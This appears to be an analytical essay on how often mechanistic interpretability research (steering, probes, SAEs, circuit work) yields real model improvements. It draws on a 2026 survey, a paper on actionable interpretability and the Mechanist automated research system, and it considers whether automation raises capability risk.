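Steering, probes, SAEs and research on attention heads have all improved some model on some task, but people tend to write about the successes they find striking, so we need evidence that covers many methods to judge how often interpretability research improves models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of practical uses for mechanistic interpretability, lists more than 200 papers.

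### Counting the papers by area

The survey sorts papers by the part of the model they study, how they locate that part and how they change it. The part may be a neuron, an attention head, an MLP, the residual stream, an SAE feature or the representation of an input token. The survey recognises three kinds of change:

- Vector arithmetic adds or subtracts a direction, as in steering. It also covers merging several fine-tuned models by combining the changes in their weights.
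- Amplitude manipulation scales, removes or replaces activations.
- Targeted optimisation edits or trains selected weights.

ROME, for example, counts as targeted optimisation of an MLP.

Zhang and colleagues also group the papers by purpose: alignment (safety, bias and personas), capability (languages, knowledge and reasoning) and efficiency (training and using models with fewer resources). The table below counts the rows in their list for each of the tags closest to the field's main areas. A row can have more than one of these tags, so the counts in the first five lines overlap.

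| Tag | Alignment | Capability | Efficiency | Total | No change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector arithmetic | 32 | 25 | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| Probing | 10 | 15 | 2 | 27 | 10 |
| SAE features | 7 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Circuit discovery | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Magnitude analysis | 17 | 36 | 51 | 104 | 27 |
| All rows | 69 | 99 | 65 | 233 | 52 |

About 70 per cent of the rows (164 of 233) come under capability or efficiency. The survey's purpose was to show how interpretability can improve models, so this doesn't mean that 70 per cent of interpretability research makes models more capable or efficient.

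Magnitude analysis, the largest group, has the weakest link to mechanistic interpretability. It ranks parts of a network by simple measurements, such as the size of their activations or weights. It accounts for 51 of the 65 efficiency rows, many of them on skipping layers, dropping tokens or storing numbers with fewer bits. An engineer can do all of this without knowing what the parts compute. The other 14 efficiency rows include the work on retrieval heads.

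The survey has no separate tags for model editing or small-model theory. It puts the editing methods ROME and MEMIT under knowledge. It puts research on grokking under efficient training, because measurements from inside a network might help developers decide when to stop or continue a training run.

### Listed papers that improved nothing

A paper listed under capability or efficiency didn't necessarily make a model better. Olsson and colleagues' study of induction heads and Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition are both listed under efficient training, though neither made training more efficient. One paper on reducing toxic text appears under both safety and knowledge. Conversely, the alignment group includes a study in which steering a model towards a professional role, such as chemist, improved its performance on tasks in that field.

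The tags also depend partly on judgement. One method for editing attention heads is tagged as targeted optimisation under "knowledge" and as vector arithmetic under "efficient training".

At least one of the listed successes may be a failure. Zhang and colleagues say that Mondal and others (2025) used neurons that respond to particular languages to achieve significant gains while updating less than 1 per cent of a model. But *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites Mondal and others for the claim that such neurons do not help a model transfer what it learns from one language to another. Both are probably citing *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025).

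### What a count of successes cannot show

Even a list of genuine gains would not give a success rate, because it leaves out most failed attempts. If the 58 rows for vector arithmetic came from 100 attempts, the method would work 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent if they came from 1,000. Steering is quick to try, so it may have more published successes and more unpublished failures than other areas.

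The field is also much larger than the survey's list. For an automated research system called Mechanist, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) collected about 13,000 papers and blog posts on how AI models work. The survey's 233 rows equal less than 2 per cent of that number. This is not an estimate of how often the research succeeds, because Zhang and colleagues did not try to find every success and Wang and colleagues defined the subject broadly. But readers can learn little about the typical paper from a list this short.

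A count also gives every paper the same weight. StreamingLLM, which several companies added to their software, counts as much as the paper on a network that learned to add numbers modulo 113.

### Why many findings lead to no action

Orgad, Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count only actions that people would not have taken otherwise.

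Orgad and colleagues judge work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action is useful. They rate model editing, ReFT, and a study that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to human players highly on both counts. The early idea that MLPs work like memories neither specified an action nor showed that one was useful, but it led later researchers towards model editing.

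Some of the most impressive results that Orgad and colleagues cite did not require explaining how a network computes its answers. One robotics study estimated which training examples harmed performance and got state-of-the-art results with only 33 per cent of the data. Another study matched GPT-4 while cutting costs by up to 98 per cent, by using uncertainty to decide where to send each question. Orgad and colleagues also say that induction heads directly influenced Mamba's selective updates, but the evidence from Mamba's designers does not support a claim that strong.

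Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that their successful examples are a relatively small fraction of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of the submitted papers were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The rest did not necessarily lead to any action, and researchers elsewhere in the field had less reason to aim for one. Orgad and colleagues also cite a 2024 citation analysis by Mosbach and others, which found that interpretability papers mostly influence how people think. Most citations did not credit the papers with a change to training, architecture or evaluation.

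Orgad and colleagues blame three kinds of obstacle:

- Conferences accept new methods without any demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.
- Many studies use small models and simple tasks, such as predicting a single token, and leave out comparisons with other approaches.
- The methods take expertise to use, and most require access to a model's weights.

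The need for access to model weights limits outside researchers much more than it limits the companies that build the leading models. These companies have their own weights and can hire the experts, so this obstacle does little to reduce capability risk.

The other obstacles may shrink if the field follows the paper's advice. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to test their findings on large models, compare them with prompting and fine-tuning, and check that an intervention leaves other abilities intact. These tests would make exaggerated claims easier to spot and show developers which findings are worth using. Orgad and colleagues note that some researchers regard performance gains as a dual-use problem, but they themselves treat better performance and better safety as legitimate goals.

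### Comparisons with simpler methods

Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat the alternatives for little extra effort. Few independent comparisons cover several methods or tasks, and most of those don't measure gains in capability. *AxBench* tested control over what a model writes about, and found that prompting beat every steering method. MIB, a benchmark that Orgad and colleagues cite, compares ways of locating circuits and variables but doesn't show whether locating them improves a model.

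*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) comes closer, with 17 tasks and 18 models. It compares LoRA with a "shift adapter", apparently a small trained shift in a model's activations. When one method enabled a model to answer questions it had previously got wrong, the other typically enabled it to answer 82 per cent of the same questions. The overlap would have been 51 per cent if the questions each method fixed were a random selection from those the original model got wrong. The overlap exceeded chance on every task. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, it was 68 per cent, compared with 22 per cent by chance.

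The two methods agreed with each other about as closely as repeated runs of a single method do. This suggests that changing activations brings out much the same abilities as ordinary fine-tuning, so switching from LoRA would add few new abilities to a developer's model.

Barez and colleagues report that current mechanistic tools did not clearly help AI agents study models. The tools tested included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Agents can also learn about a model by questioning it directly, so access to its internals helps only if it adds to what they can learn that way.

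### Mechanist

Mechanist is a more ambitious attempt to automate the research. Its AI agents propose a hypothesis about a model, run experiments, check the results and revise the hypothesis or the experiment. A person sets the goal and can intervene along the way. The agents can use a library of 32 methods in 11 families, including probing, SAEs, circuit discovery and steering. Each method comes with code, instructions and notes on common failures. In the paper's four case studies, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

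Wang and colleagues report two improvements to models. The first concerns questions about what someone believes. If a model is told that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, it may wrongly answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or give the true location, New Jersey, when asked what James believes.

The agents used gradients to find attention heads that mattered for each kind of question, then tested the heads by switching them off. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, switching off one head reduced accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86 to 34 per cent but barely affected the model's predictions of ordinary text. The agents then trained a probe to recognise the kind of question and amplify the matching heads. The table gives the net gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about facts that the probe had not seen in training.

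| Model | Hint in the prompt | Amplified heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 15.3 |
| Pythia-1B | 3.1 | 8.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The gain shrinks as the models grow. The hint is a weak baseline for base models like these, and Wang and colleagues don't compare the method with fine-tuning on the examples used to train the probe. Another problem for their explanation of the gain is that the largest improvement was in Pythia-410M, the only one of the three models in which they couldn't cleanly localise the heads. That model had the most room to improve, so amplifying roughly the right heads may have been enough.

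Commercial models have a related weakness. On a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the true fact when asked for it, but correctly answered only 49 to 69 per cent of the questions about someone else's belief. Wang and colleagues could not examine or amplify these models' heads, so nobody knows whether the method would help them.

The second improvement is in Evo2, a model that generates DNA sequences. The agents searched the descriptions of an existing SAE's features, found one for alpha helices, a common spiral structure in proteins, and strengthened it while the model generated DNA. Across 900 sequences, the predicted helix content of the resulting proteins rose from 43.8 to 56.6 per cent. Strengthening a random feature instead gave 43.2 per cent. Strengthening the alpha-helix feature further raised the helix content more but produced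 fewer valid genes.

Wang and colleagues present steering as an alternative to generating many sequences and keeping the best, which takes a lot of computation. But they compare it only with the unsteered model and the random feature, so the experiment doesn't show that steering takes less computation or works better than selection. The result also relies on another model's predictions of protein structure, not on laboratory tests.

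Both improvements came from changing activations while a model was running, once with attention heads and once with an SAE feature. They are evidence that an automated system can find a mechanism and then use it, at least in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### How automation could raise the risk

Hobbhahn and Chan rated results such as the discovery of another circuit as low risk, partly because each one adds little. Few people would spend a week testing whether such a result improves a model. But if an AI agent can run the test for a few dollars, a company could try every published circuit, feature and direction on its own models.

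Suppose 1 finding in 100 gives a real improvement and each test costs $5,000 in researchers' time. Finding one improvement then costs about $500,000 on average. If automation cuts the cost of a test to $50, the average falls to about $5,000, so many more findings are worth testing even though the success rate hasn't changed.

Cheap tests also produce false successes. Among 1,000 findings, 10 would be real improvements. If a test passed all 10 but also wrongly passed 5 per cent of the rest, about 50 useless findings would get through, and only one apparent success in six would be real. A second, independent test with the same error rates would keep the 10 real improvements and only two or three false ones.

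*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use SAE tools to make discoveries about a model. The agents could design comparisons that ruled out false leads, but they often misinterpreted their measurements. These mistakes matter more for safety than for capability. An agent that misunderstands a feature may wrongly report that a model is honest, but a developer who wants better maths scores can ignore the agent's explanation and check the scores.

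A good library of methods may reduce such mistakes. Wang and colleagues gave three systems claims from 16 interpretability papers, but not the papers, and asked them to design and run tests of the claims. Human experts rated one of the systems, Mechanist, at 83 to 92 per cent on four aspects of reliability, about 9 to 13 per cent higher than Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent. One difference was that Mechanist tuned the steering strength on separate data, while Claude Code used a fixed strength.

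There is little evidence that automation has already made models more capable. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) used an agent to test competing hypotheses about features, which produced better explanations of them but did not improve the model. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer gain, though from outside mechanistic interpretability. It used an automated search to design statistical models that AI agents could easily read, which raised programming agents' scores on a data-science benchmark by up to 73 per cent.

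Automation saves researchers' time but doesn't reduce the computation their experiments need. Zhang and colleagues say that locating mechanisms in fine detail takes a prohibitive amount of computation above about 100 billion parameters, so agents may have to search for improvements in small models, and these may not transfer to larger ones. Developers can also use agents to try ordinary changes to training that don't involve interpretability. If automation makes both kinds of trial equally easy to run, companies will find more improvements of every kind, but interpretability's share of them may not grow.
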